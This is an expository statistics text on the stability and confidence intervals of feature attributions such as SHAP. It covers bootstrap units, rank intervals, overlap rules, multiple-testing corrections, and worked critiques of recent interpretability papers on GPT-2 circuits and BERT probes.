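Stability is weak evidence of correctness because random error is not the only thing that can go wrong. The procedure that always returns (5, 5) has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible value, but Yeh and colleagues call such a constant explanation "vacuous".

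Practical methods can be stable for a similar reason. Hwang and colleagues greatly reduced the variation between runs by replacing the random background rows with cluster centres that summarize the training data. They then compared the results with SHAP values computed from the full training set. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the top-three lists from cluster centres differed from the full-data list by more than the researchers' threshold, compared with 6% of those from random background samples. The cluster centres consistently gave a different answer from the full training set, whereas results from the random samples varied around roughly the right one. Hwang and colleagues point out that cluster centres define a different target, so the result is wrong only if the analyst presents it as an attribution relative to the full training data.

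A stable and faithful attribution may still reveal little about the world. The classifier that relied on the word "Posting" to recognize messages about atheism would probably rely on it again after retraining on resampled messages, because the word would still be correlated with the topic in the new sample.

The importance of instability also depends on what someone intends to explain. In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, a model refuses a loan, and SHAP ranks the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the main reasons. A second run on the same model and applicant puts savings, the checking account and credit history at the top. The lender can't rely on either list to explain the decision until it has reduced the sampling error. If the lists had come from two retrained models, each could be a correct explanation of its own model, and the applicant would need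 the one for the model that made the decision.

A biologist choosing genes for laboratory tests has the opposite priority, because the biology doesn't depend on any one model. If the top gene changes with every retraining, the data do not identify a single most important gene. A gene with a low average rank may still be important, though, because sharing credit with a near-duplicate would also lower its rank.

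## Confidence intervals for attributions: an interval around what?

The lender and the biologist could start from the same data and still need different confidence intervals, because they want to know different numbers. The exact number that an interval is meant to contain is its target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. Four targets are common for feature attributions:

1. The exact attribution of one fixed model at one input, which is what the lender needs.
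2. The average attribution of that model over a population of inputs.
3. The average attribution over the models that the same training procedure would produce from new data.
4. The feature's importance in the process that generated the data. This depends on the true relationship between the features and the outcome, not on any trained model, and is closest to what the biologist needs.

*But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes model auditing from scientific inquiry. For example, an auditor asks how a climate model's predictions depend on CO2 emissions, while a scientist asks how the actual temperature depends on them.

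### Four targets, four widths

The thermometer example shows how much the choice of target matters. Suppose the two readings in a room, x₁ and x₂, are always equal and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Model A uses only x₁ and model B only x₂. With a reference of zero, the contribution of x₁ is x₁ in model A and 0 in model B.

| Target for x₁ | What a repetition changes | Interval |
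|---|---|---|
| Contribution in model A at the input (1, 1) | nothing, since the calculation is exact | 1, with no width |
| Mean absolute contribution in model A | the 1,000 inputs | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Mean absolute contribution over retrained models | the 25 training sets | 0.23 to 0.54 |
| Mean absolute contribution in the true process | all the data | 0 to 0.80 |

The third row assumes that 12 of 25 models trained on fresh data resemble A and the other 13 resemble B. The interval in the last row, by contrast, is wide because the readings never differ, so no amount of data can show what the temperature would be if they did. Every linear rule with non-negative weights that add up to 1 fits equally well, and the contribution of x₁ depends on which rule is right.

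The interval for a single input can also be wider than the interval for an average over inputs. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), ten random feature orders give a Shapley estimate with a standard deviation of 0.16, so the interval for this input runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Averaging over 1,000 such inputs reduces the standard deviation to 0.005.

The quantity that an interval estimates also depends on the analyst's settings, such as the reference value. In the earlier bootstrap example, the reference for x₁ was zero, and the ten inputs gave an average contribution of 4 for x₁, with an interval from 2.8 to 5.2. Changing the reference to 3.5 lowers the average to 0.5 and shifts the interval to −0.7 to 1.7. Neither interval accounts for uncertainty about which reference to use.

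### The percentile bootstrap and its unit

The bootstrap interval from the ten-input example, known as the percentile bootstrap, works for several of these targets, provided that the analyst resamples the right things:

1. Decide which units would be new if someone repeated the study.
2. Draw as many units as the data contain, with replacement, and keep all the measurements from one unit together.
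3. Recompute the estimate, including every step that a new study would repeat. If the target involves new models, this means retraining.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results, as before.

Extra repetitions make the endpoints steadier but add no data. In the example with ten inputs, each endpoint varies by about 0.16 between runs with 100 repetitions and by about 0.016 with 10,000. The interval is about 2.4 wide in both cases, and halving its width would take about 40 inputs.

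The choice of unit is easy to get wrong when a study measures each input several times. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) tested how stable SHAP values are in models that detect attacks on networks of connected devices. The study made ten slightly altered copies of each of 100 traffic records, half of them attacks. It kept up to five copies per record, using only those that kept the predicted class and changed the model's confidence by at most 0.05. For an XGBoost model, this produced 463 comparisons from 98 records.

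Those 463 comparisons are not 463 independent observations, because copies of the same record tend to give similar results. If each record has m copies and the results for two copies of one record have a correlation of r, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent copies by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

With five copies of each record and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so resampling copies would give an interval about 1.7 times too narrow. Tolay avoided this by averaging the copies of each record and then resampling records 10,000 times. For XGBoost, the average Jaccard index of the top five features was 0.783, with an interval from 0.763 to 0.804.

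The records also determine which population the interval describes. For the decision tree in the same study, the attributions changed by a relative 0.162 on average, with an interval from 0.130 to 0.197. The average change was 0.279 for attacks and 0.046 for benign traffic. The interval applies to a population with equal numbers of attack and benign records. About 95% of the study's main test set is attacks, and reweighting the two averages to match gives about 0.27, well outside the interval.

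An analyst with one dataset can retrain on bootstrap samples, and the spread of the results estimates how much one model's attributions would vary with new training data. Dividing that spread by the square root of the number of retrainings would be a mistake, because the retrained models all draw on the same rows. *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2024) treats retrained models as the independent units in one example, with up to 40 models each trained on 3,000 of the same 6,172 criminal records, so the training sets overlap. Adding models narrows such an interval around the average for this dataset but does not reduce the uncertainty about new defendants.

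Refitting can also miss the fourth target. Marx and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on only one of three features, and that feature was highly correlated with another. When they refitted a linear model to 100 subsamples of the data, the models consistently understated the importance of the feature that mattered. This is likely because the subsamples all shared the chance errors of the one dataset they came from.

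### Ensembles, tests and conformal sets

Other methods also produce a range for each feature, but their ranges are around different quantities. *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) trains a second model to explain the first. It masks one feature at a time, records how much the first model's loss rises, and divides each rise by the total. If masking one of two features raises the loss by 0.3 and masking the other raises it by 0.1, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The second model learns to predict these shares, so it can explain new inputs without their correct labels.

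One way to get intervals is to draw bootstrap samples of the training inputs, train an explanation model on each, and report the median and quantiles of each feature's predicted share of the attribution. The interval's width reflects how much the explanation depends on the sample used to train the explanation model. It doesn't include variation in the model being explained, which stays fixed, or any error common to all the explanation models.

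Schwab and Karlen checked the intervals on 100 images of handwritten digits. Wider intervals tended to go with larger errors in a pixel's rank, even with only five explainers, and the correlation was higher with 100 explainers. The widths are therefore useful as a warning, but, as with the intervals for tree models, a correlation does not show that the intervals are wide enough. The test images had labels, so the researchers could have checked this directly by computing the exact shares and counting how many intervals contained them.

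*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduces MeTFA, a method for a single input. It adds random noise to the input, computes an attribution for each noisy copy, and constructs an interval for each feature's median attribution. The noisy copies are legitimate sampling units here because the median being estimated is defined by the noise around that one input.

The interval relies on the fact that each sampled attribution has a 50% chance of falling below the true median. The number that do is therefore like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. Suppose ten noisy copies give these attributions for one pixel, in order:

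0.10, 0.22, 0.25, 0.27, 0.30, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.41, 0.95

The median lies below the second-smallest value only if at most one of the ten samples fell below the median, which has a probability of 11/1,024. The same probability applies at the other end, so the interval from 0.22 to 0.41 contains the median with a probability of 97.9%. The paper's theorem places the endpoints at the smallest and the ninth value, which is also valid but lopsided. The outlier of 0.95 doesn't affect the interval, and the calculation doesn't require a normal distribution. A 95% interval requires at least six copies.

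A different kind of noise would define a different median, and neither median has to equal the attribution at the original input. The guarantee also applies to each pixel separately, so in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 1,000 of the 97.9% intervals would be expected to fail to contain their medians.

Marx and colleagues build intervals for the fourth target, the explanation of the unknown best model. One of their methods collects every model whose loss on the data is within a set margin of the lowest, and reports the smallest and largest attributions among them. For the thermometers, this set would include both A and B, so the interval would span both answers. The guarantee holds for any true model within the class considered, but the intervals tend to be wide. Finding the exact extremes is also hard, and the researchers' approximate search can miss them, which makes the interval too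 narrow.

Their conformal method gives narrower intervals but requires a prior, a probability distribution over possible true models. Conformal prediction takes a rough measure of uncertainty and adjusts it until the resulting intervals contain known answers often enough. Here, the known answers come from drawing models from the prior and computing their explanations.

The resulting 95% coverage is an average over the prior. Suppose 90% of the models in the prior are simple and 10% are complex. Intervals that always cover the answer for simple models, but only half the time for complex ones, meet the guarantee exactly. If the true process is complex, the interval then has only a 50% chance of covering the answer.

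### Why a fitted model gives biased importance

A common shortcut for estimating the fourth target is to train one model, average its absolute or squared SHAP values over many inputs, and bootstrap the inputs. The resulting interval can be narrow but centered on the wrong number.

Suppose a feature has no real effect, but the fitted model gives it a SHAP value of 0.1 for half the inputs and −0.1 for the rest. The signed values average to zero, but the mean absolute value is 0.1 and the mean square is 0.01. Because every absolute value is the same, the bootstrap interval for the mean absolute value is a single point at 0.1, and explaining more inputs would not move it toward zero.

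The error can also go the other way. If training shrinks every SHAP value by 10%, a true value of 1 becomes 0.9 and its square becomes 0.81, so the importance is 19% too low.

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, correct for this. Their target is the average of |φ(X)|ᵖ, where φ is the feature's SHAP value in the true relationship between features and outcome. Setting p = 1 gives the mean absolute SHAP value, and p = 2 gives the mean squared one. They take two observations at a time, (X, Y) and (X′, Y′), and compute

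$$|\hat\phi(X)|^p + \gamma(X)\big[\psi(X,X';\hat\mu)-\hat\phi(X)\big] + \alpha(X')\big[Y'-\hat\mu(X')\big]$$

Here μ̂ is a fitted model of the outcome, φ̂ is an estimate of the SHAP values, and ψ is the Shapley calculation with X′ supplying the missing features. The estimate is the average over all pairs of observations.

The expression starts with the usual shortcut and adds two corrections. The γ term corrects errors in φ̂. It multiplies the gap between the Shapley calculation and φ̂ by the slope of the power function, which for squares is twice the estimated SHAP value. In the example with 10% shrinkage and an accurate μ̂, the correction is 2 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.18. This raises the estimate from 0.81 to 0.99, leaving an error of 0.01, the square of the original 10%.

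The α term corrects errors in μ̂, which would otherwise carry over into ψ. It compares the model's predictions with the actual outcomes and weights each difference by how much an error at that point would affect the feature's importance. SHAP evaluates the model on mixtures of two observations' features, so the weights also depend on how common such mixtures are in the real data.

Absolute values need an extra step because |φ| has a corner at zero, where its slope is undefined. This matters because a feature may be irrelevant for part of the population. Whitehouse and colleagues replace |φ| with the smooth function |φ|·tanh(β|φ|). With β = 10, a value of 0.5 is almost unchanged, but 0.05 becomes 0.023. A larger β reduces this distortion but makes the curve bend more sharply near zero, which magnifies errors in φ̂. β should therefore increase with the sample size, but more slowly than √n.

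With these corrections the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, so the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The observations are independent, the outcome is bounded, and the analyst estimates φ̂, μ̂, γ and α on separate data.
- Mixing two observations' features does not produce combinations that are impossible, or far too rare, in the real data. The thermometers fail this condition, because mixing the readings from two rooms makes x₁ and x₂ differ.
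- The estimates are accurate enough. For squares, the error in φ̂ has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 observations. The uncorrected shortcut would need errors that shrink faster than n^(−1/2), or 0.01, which is generally unattainable.
- For absolute values, φ̂ has to be more accurate still, and the non-zero SHAP values must not pile up too steeply near zero. How fast β should grow depends on how steep the pile is, which the analyst usually doesn't know.

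A feature with no effect at all needs separate treatment, because the estimated standard error then shrinks toward zero and the normal approximation fails. The proposed remedy is to set a minimum for the variance, which makes some intervals wider than necessary. (The paper's formula takes the smaller of the estimated variance and the minimum, but the remedy requires the larger.)

The experiments test a related method for estimating the SHAP values themselves, not how often the intervals contain the target. In simulations with five features, the corrected method had lower error than the uncorrected one. The simulation was favourable because the weights for feature mixtures were computed with a normal distribution, the type that had generated the data. The theory supports the intervals in large samples, but how well they perform with a few thousand observations is still an open question.

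### Intervals for ranks

Many users of a bar chart care mainly about the order of the bars. Neuhof and Benjamini define a feature's true rank as the rank it would have if the analyst could explain infinitely many inputs with the same model and attribution method. This is a ranked version of the second target on the list.

If we rank the features in every bootstrap sample and report the middle 90% of each feature's ranks, the intervals can miss the true ranks too often. This is because resampling starts from the observed order, which is partly due to luck. Suppose 30 features have nearly equal importance and independent errors of the same size. The feature that comes first in the sample usually does so by luck, and its 90% bootstrap interval covers only about the top dozen ranks, even though its true rank could be anywhere from 1 to 30. Even if each interval contained the true rank 90% of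 the time, the chance that all 30 did so at once could be much lower.

Neuhof and Benjamini build the intervals from comparisons between pairs of features instead. For each pair, they test whether the average difference in importance over the same inputs is distinguishable from zero. They then tighten the tests to limit the chance of even one false conclusion to 10%. Seven features require 42 one-sided tests, so under Holm's procedure, a standard adjustment, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.1/42, or about 0.0024. The next has to be below 0.1/41, and so on. With rank 1 as the least important of d features, the interval for each feature is

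$$\big[\,1 + \text{number of features significantly below it},\;\; d - \text{number significantly above it}\,\big]$$

They applied this to a model of bicycle rentals, using the SHAP values of 50 inputs:

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP value | Observed rank | 90% interval for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 7 | 7 to 7 |
| Year | 44.8 | 6 | 6 to 6 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | 5 | 4 to 5 |
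| Working day | 29.0 | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Month | 24.0 | 3 | 3 to 4 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 2 | 2 to 2 |
| Day | 5.7 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

"Working day" was significantly above two features and below two others, so its rank lies between 3 and 5. The 90% confidence level applies to all seven intervals together, so it is safe to look at the results before selecting features, for example by keeping every feature whose interval reaches the top three ranks.

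### Checking coverage

Coverage is the share of repetitions in which an interval contains its target. The target is usually unknown for real data, so researchers check coverage by simulation. They create a population in which they can calculate the target, draw a dataset from it, build the interval, and record whether it contains the target. They repeat this many times and compare the share of intervals that contain the target with the stated confidence level. This share is subject to sampling error. With 100 repetitions, it will typically fall between 87% and 93% if the true coverage is 90%.

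Width also matters, because an interval that included every possible rank would have perfect coverage. In most of Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, the goal was 90% coverage, but their intervals contained all the true ranks almost 100% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. The simple bootstrap of ranks fell short of that goal in some conditions.

Their own method broke down in a simulation with 30 features whose SHAP values were occasionally extreme. The table shows how often all 30 intervals were right, for Holm's procedure and for Min-P, an adjustment that uses the bootstrap:

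| Inputs explained | Holm | Min-P |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 63% |
| 500 | 1% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 1% | 14% |

Neuhof and Benjamini attribute the failure to rare extreme values, which strongly affect the averages, and recommend a more robust test for such data. Coverage fell as the sample grew, which is odd because tests of averages normally become more reliable with more data. Errors in the "true" ranks, which are also estimated from a finite sample, may have contributed.

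A report of "95% coverage" has to state the target, because the same interval can cover one target reliably and another not at all. For the feature with no real effect, a bootstrap interval over inputs would cover the fitted model's value of 0.1 in every repetition but would never cover the true importance of zero.

Intervals can also have good coverage when the attribution has nothing to do with the model. A procedure that gives x₁ a random number between 0 and 10 for every input has a long-run average of 5, and with 1,000 inputs a typical 95% interval runs from 4.8 to 5.2. About 95% of such intervals will contain 5, so the procedure passes the coverage test. If the average contribution of x₁ to the model's score is really 4, a tester will find the problem only by checking the intervals against 4 instead of 5.

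## When two attributions differ: what non-overlapping intervals show

Analysts often judge whether two estimates differ by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. For a single comparison planned in advance, non-overlapping 95% intervals are good evidence of a difference. But overlapping intervals are not evidence that the quantities are equal.

### The overlap rule

Suppose two estimates have standard errors s₁ and s₂, and their errors are roughly normal. Each 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side of its estimate, so the intervals separate when the gap between the estimates is larger than

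$$1.96\,(s_1 + s_2)$$

A direct test uses the standard error of the difference instead. If the errors of the two estimates have a correlation of ρ, this is

$$s_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho\, s_1 s_2}$$

The difference is significant at the 5% level when the gap is larger than 1.96 times the standard error of the difference. If the two targets were equal, a gap that large would occur less than 5% of the time. This standard error is at most s₁ + s₂, which it reaches when ρ = −1, so intervals that don't overlap always imply a significant difference.

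Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant at the 5% level, because the standard error of the difference is usually much smaller than s₁ + s₂. With independent errors of the same size s, it is 1.41s. The intervals touch when the gap is 3.92s, which is 2.77 standard errors of the difference. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the targets were equal, is then about 0.006. An analyst who requires the intervals to separate is in effect using a 0.6% test instead of a 5% one.

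For example, suppose an analyst estimates the average contributions of x₁ and x₂ from separate sets of inputs and gets 4 and 3, each with a standard error of 0.3. The 95% intervals run from 3.4 to 4.6 and from 2.4 to 3.6, so they overlap. But the standard error of the difference is 0.42, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 1.8, and the p-value is 0.018.

Statisticians have warned for decades that two confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. In *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, Schenker and Gentleman (2001) compared the standard test with checking for overlap, a method they said data analysts often use. By the rule of thumb in Cumming's *Inference by eye* (2008), two 95% intervals for independent means can overlap by about half the length of one arm before the p-value reaches 0.05. Greenland and colleagues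 list the belief that overlap rules out a significant difference as a misinterpretation. In the journal editorial *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, Fisher (2026) says this belief is still common and advises authors to report the size of an effect and its uncertainty instead of a verdict.

Some researchers draw narrower intervals, so that two intervals just touch when the difference reaches significance at the 5% level. If the errors are independent and equal, this requires intervals of about 83%, the example given in *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, a study of dice experiments. Simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values* favoured 84%. In one set of 10,000 comparisons between samples with the same true mean, the 95% intervals failed to overlap 0.5% of the time and the 84% intervals 4.6% of the time.

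The right confidence level changes if the errors are unequal or correlated. If one standard error is three times the other, the right level is about 88%. The two thermometers are an extreme case of correlation, because each retrained model relies on one reading or the other. Whenever the average contribution of x₁ comes out too high, that of x₂ comes out too low by the same amount, so ρ is −1. The 83% intervals would then fail to overlap about 17% of the time even if the two thermometers were equally important.

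The derivation assumes normal errors, but a weaker guarantee holds without that assumption. If two targets are equal and their intervals do not overlap, at least one interval must have missed its target. If each interval misses 5% of the time, equal targets will produce non-overlapping intervals at most 10% of the time.

### Two methods scored on the same inputs

Researchers usually test competing attribution methods on the same inputs, which makes the errors positively correlated. Suppose methods A and B get these faithfulness scores on eight inputs:

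| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.575 |
| B | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.525 |
| A − B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.050 |

Each mean has a standard error of 0.054. With only eight inputs, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 2.36 instead of 1.96, so the intervals run from 0.45 to 0.70 for A and from 0.40 to 0.65 for B. They overlap heavily, and a test that treated the two rows as independent samples would give a p-value of about 0.5.

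In the bottom row, by contrast, the standard error is only 0.0033, so the 95% interval for the mean difference runs from 0.042 to 0.058, far from zero. A simpler check leads to the same conclusion. All eight differences have the same sign, which would happen only 2 times in 256 if neither method tended to score higher.

The separate intervals are wide because some inputs are much harder than others. But the same inputs are hard for both methods, so the two rows have a correlation of 0.998. The last term in the formula for the standard error of the difference therefore nearly cancels the terms before it. The bootstrap gives the same benefit if the analyst resamples inputs, keeps both scores for each input together, and computes the difference each time. Neuhof and Benjamini's rank intervals also rely on differences between features over the same inputs.

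The narrow interval shows that A scores higher on this metric for inputs like these, but not that a difference of 0.05 is large enough to matter or that the metric measures the right thing.

### Ten features, 45 comparisons

The overlap rule applies to one comparison that the analyst chose before seeing the data. But a bar chart of ten features has 45 pairs, and readers are drawn to the pairs furthest apart.

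Suppose all ten features are equally important and the errors in their estimates are independent and equal. Testing every pair at the 5% level produces 2.25 false differences on average, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. The overlap rule is stricter and produces only about 0.25 false differences on average, but at least one pair of 95% intervals will still fail to overlap in about 15% of such studies.

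The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a pair would need a p-value below 0.0011. Holm's procedure, used earlier for rank intervals, is a little less strict. Both limit the chance of even one false difference, which is a high standard for an analyst who is looking for leads and can tolerate a few false ones.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those it accepts. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

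$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

The k tests with the smallest p-values then count as findings. If the tests are independent, no more than 5% of findings should be false on average. Researchers often report an adjusted p-value, or q-value, which is the lowest level at which a test would count as a finding.

### SHAP and the features of a sparse autoencoder

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) uses this correction in a study of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The researchers trained small classifiers on a sparse autoencoder's features to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and computed attributions for the classifiers' outputs. They then raised each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how the relative probabilities of "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word changed.

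They computed up to two rank correlations per method across the 116 features. The "importance" correlation compares the sizes of the attributions with the sizes of the effects, while the "direction" correlation also uses their signs. These are the results for a classifier with one hidden layer, with raw p-values recalculated from the published correlations:

| Test | Correlation | Raw p-value | Threshold | q-value |
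|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, importance | 0.279 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Integrated gradients, importance | 0.278 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Gradient times input, importance | 0.197 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.080 |
| SHAP, direction | −0.157 | 0.092 | 0.029 | 0.162 |
| Integrated gradients, direction | −0.046 | 0.62 | 0.036 | 0.862 |
| Gradient times input, direction | −0.031 | 0.74 | 0.043 | 0.862 |
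| Classifier's weights, importance | −0.011 | 0.91 | 0.050 | 0.911 |

Gradient times input would have passed as the only planned test. As the third of seven, it needed a p-value below 0.021 and failed.

The paper reports that four of eight tests passed for a linear classifier. But SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input are mathematically identical for such a classifier, so only four of the tests were distinct, and two of those passed: SHAP's importance correlation (0.256) and the direction correlation of the classifier's own weights (0.410). Counting SHAP three times did not change its q-value of 0.011, because the duplicates doubled both its rank and the number of tests.

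The study gives no good evidence that either SHAP or gradient times input is better than the other, even though SHAP passed and gradient times input failed in the table. Comparing them requires testing the difference between their two correlations, 0.279 and 0.197, over the same 116 features. The two methods' rankings have a correlation of 0.418 with each other, and a standard test that allows for this gives a p-value of about 0.4.

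A non-significant result is also weak evidence that a correlation is zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the experiment with ten random selections of 20 features each, and none of the 150 tests was significant after the correction. But with 20 features, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant even before the correction, so these tests would usually miss correlations of about 0.26, like those they found with all 116 features.

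The study's conclusion about faithfulness is harder to interpret because the attributions explain the classifiers, while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2's next word. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to find out whether the features matter to the language model. A correct attribution of the classifier could still score badly on their test if the classifier used information that GPT-2 does not use to choose between "wonderful" and "awful".

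### Rankings that cite separate intervals

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose a stability score and cite non-overlapping intervals as support for their rankings. Their Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES) adds small random noise to an input's numerical features, typically 3% of each value, and recomputes the attribution for 20 noisy copies. With D as the average absolute change in each feature's attribution, the score is

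$$\mathrm{CIES}(x) = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j\,D_j}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right)$$

The weights w are proportional to 1 for the top-ranked feature, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third, and so on. For the contributions (4, 3), the weights are ⅔ and ⅓. If the noise changes each contribution by 0.3 on average, the score is 1 − 0.3/3.67 = 0.92.

The researchers compared four tree-based models on data about customers, borrowers and employees. They trained each model with and without SMOTE, a technique that adds artificial examples of the rarer class. This gave six rankings, with 100 test cases per model and bootstrap intervals around each mean. These are the results for the employee data with SMOTE:

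| Model | Mean CIES | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.867 | 0.854 to 0.879 |
| Random forest | 0.784 | 0.760 to 0.807 |
| XGBoost | 0.771 | 0.743 to 0.795 |
| LightGBM | 0.722 | 0.689 to 0.754 |

Across the six rankings, 26 of the 36 pairs of models have separate intervals. Văduva and colleagues call the rankings "statistically robust" because most pairs separate, but a ranking depends on its neighbouring pairs, and only 8 of those 18 separate. In the table, CatBoost is clearly first, but the intervals don't establish the order of the other three models, except that the random forest ranks above LightGBM. With SMOTE on the credit data, LightGBM leads XGBoost by 0.911 to 0.910 in the paper's table of intervals, but XGBoost leads by 0.910 to 0.905 in its main results table.

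The neighbours with overlapping intervals may still differ in stability. The paper's algorithm uses the same test cases for every model, so intervals for the paired differences could be much narrower, as in the example with methods A and B. Intervals that separate only by chance are a smaller concern. If all the models were equally stable, 36 comparisons by the overlap rule would produce only about 0.2 false separations on average.

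Each interval also applies to only one trained model, so a claim about CatBoost in general would require retraining the models several times. Non-overlapping intervals do not show why the scores differ. For random forests, CIES had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the stability of the prediction, so a high score may largely reflect a model whose predictions barely change when the input changes.

Văduva and colleagues also compared CIES with a version that weights all features equally, and found significantly different scores in all 24 combinations of model and data. They conclude that CIES is better at telling models apart, but the test shows only that CIES gives higher scores. Adding 0.03 to every score would also produce a significant difference, without making the models any easier to distinguish. On average, the gap between the most and least stable models was 0.079 with CIES and 0.133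 with equal weights. The wider gap does not prove that equal weights are better, since those scores may also be noisier. A fair comparison would divide each gap by its standard error.

### A real difference that reverses at fixed size

Even when two intervals are far apart and the difference between them is real, the obvious interpretation of that difference can be wrong. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives an example from the study of circuits, which are sets of connections inside a network that supposedly carry out a behaviour. Circuits are not feature attributions, but researchers score them with some of the same metrics, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

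The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document their systems' general logic. Mahale investigated whether two competent analysts with the same model and the same tool would file the same explanation. The model, GPT-2 Small, had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to find the circuit, how to switch off connections and which evaluation metric to use, and took every option from published software. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about whether early, middle or late layers dominate and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed.

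Mahale measured disagreement with a flip rate, the probability that two different combinations of settings produce different statements. If n_c of the N combinations produce statement c, the flip rate is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

For example, if two combinations point to early layers and two to late layers, four of the six pairs disagree and the flip rate is 0.67.

Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit, with a flip rate of 0.732. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41% of these circuits, and the next most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28%. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if a large share of defensible settings support it, and the loosest standard in the study was 80%. When the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, was held constant, the flip rate was still 0.594. The median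 pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

As a comparison, Mahale drew random circuits of the same sizes. Their flip rate was 0.677, and the intervals for the two rates did not overlap. It would be easy to conclude that searching for circuits gives less stable explanations than picking connections at random. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the order reversed:

| Connections in the circuit | Number of circuits | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
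|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.454 | 0.733 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.579 | 0.658 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.426 | 0.142 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.571 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten sizes, equal-sized pairs only | 7,561 | 0.275 | 0.423 |
| All ten sizes, all pairs | 7,561 | 0.732 | 0.677 |

The reversal comes from pairs that combine circuits of different sizes, which make up about 79% of all pairs. Among these, the flip rate calculated from the published counts is 0.85 for discovered circuits and 0.74 for random ones. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touch every component of the network, so they all produce the same statement, whereas discovered circuits with 1,000 and 10,000 connections often disagree.

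The comparison at equal sizes is fairer, but it still averages over circuit sizes. Circuits with 10 connections make up 53% of the equal-sized pairs and produce most of the flips. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, the discovered circuits are less stable than the random ones. The random circuits agree there only because they include a bit of everything, so their stability doesn't count in their favour.

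The narrow interval around the pooled rate, from 0.725 to 0.738, comes from resampling combinations of settings, so it describes only variation within this grid of settings. Over half of the 7,561 circuits come from one evaluation metric, because the others often failed to produce a circuit, and a different mix of metrics would give a different rate. The interval also does not cover other models or tasks, since Mahale studied one of each.

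### Comparing a result with randomized networks

Mahale's random circuits are an example of a null comparison, in which a researcher repeats an analysis on something that lacks the structure of interest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should do this routinely. Its title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because they tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, some appeared to respond to the people's emotions.

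The paper's proposed test works as follows:

1. Compute an explanation for the trained network and a number T that measures how well it fits.
2. Replace the network's weights with random ones, run the same analysis and compute T again.
3. Repeat step 2 for B random networks.
4. Count how many of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one.

The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

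If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both counts prevents a p-value of zero and keeps the test valid however small B, the number of random networks, is. The lowest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so at least 20 random networks are needed to get below 0.05.

The paper's experiments test probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. For the language model BERT, probes at every layer predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the randomized copies.

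The other layers may still contain such information, because even a random network passes on much of the information in the words, and a probe can detect it. The comparison separates this information from what training added. As with overlapping intervals, a non-significant result may also mean that the test was too weak to detect a difference. In the sentiment experiment, the trained network's advantage grew toward the later layers.

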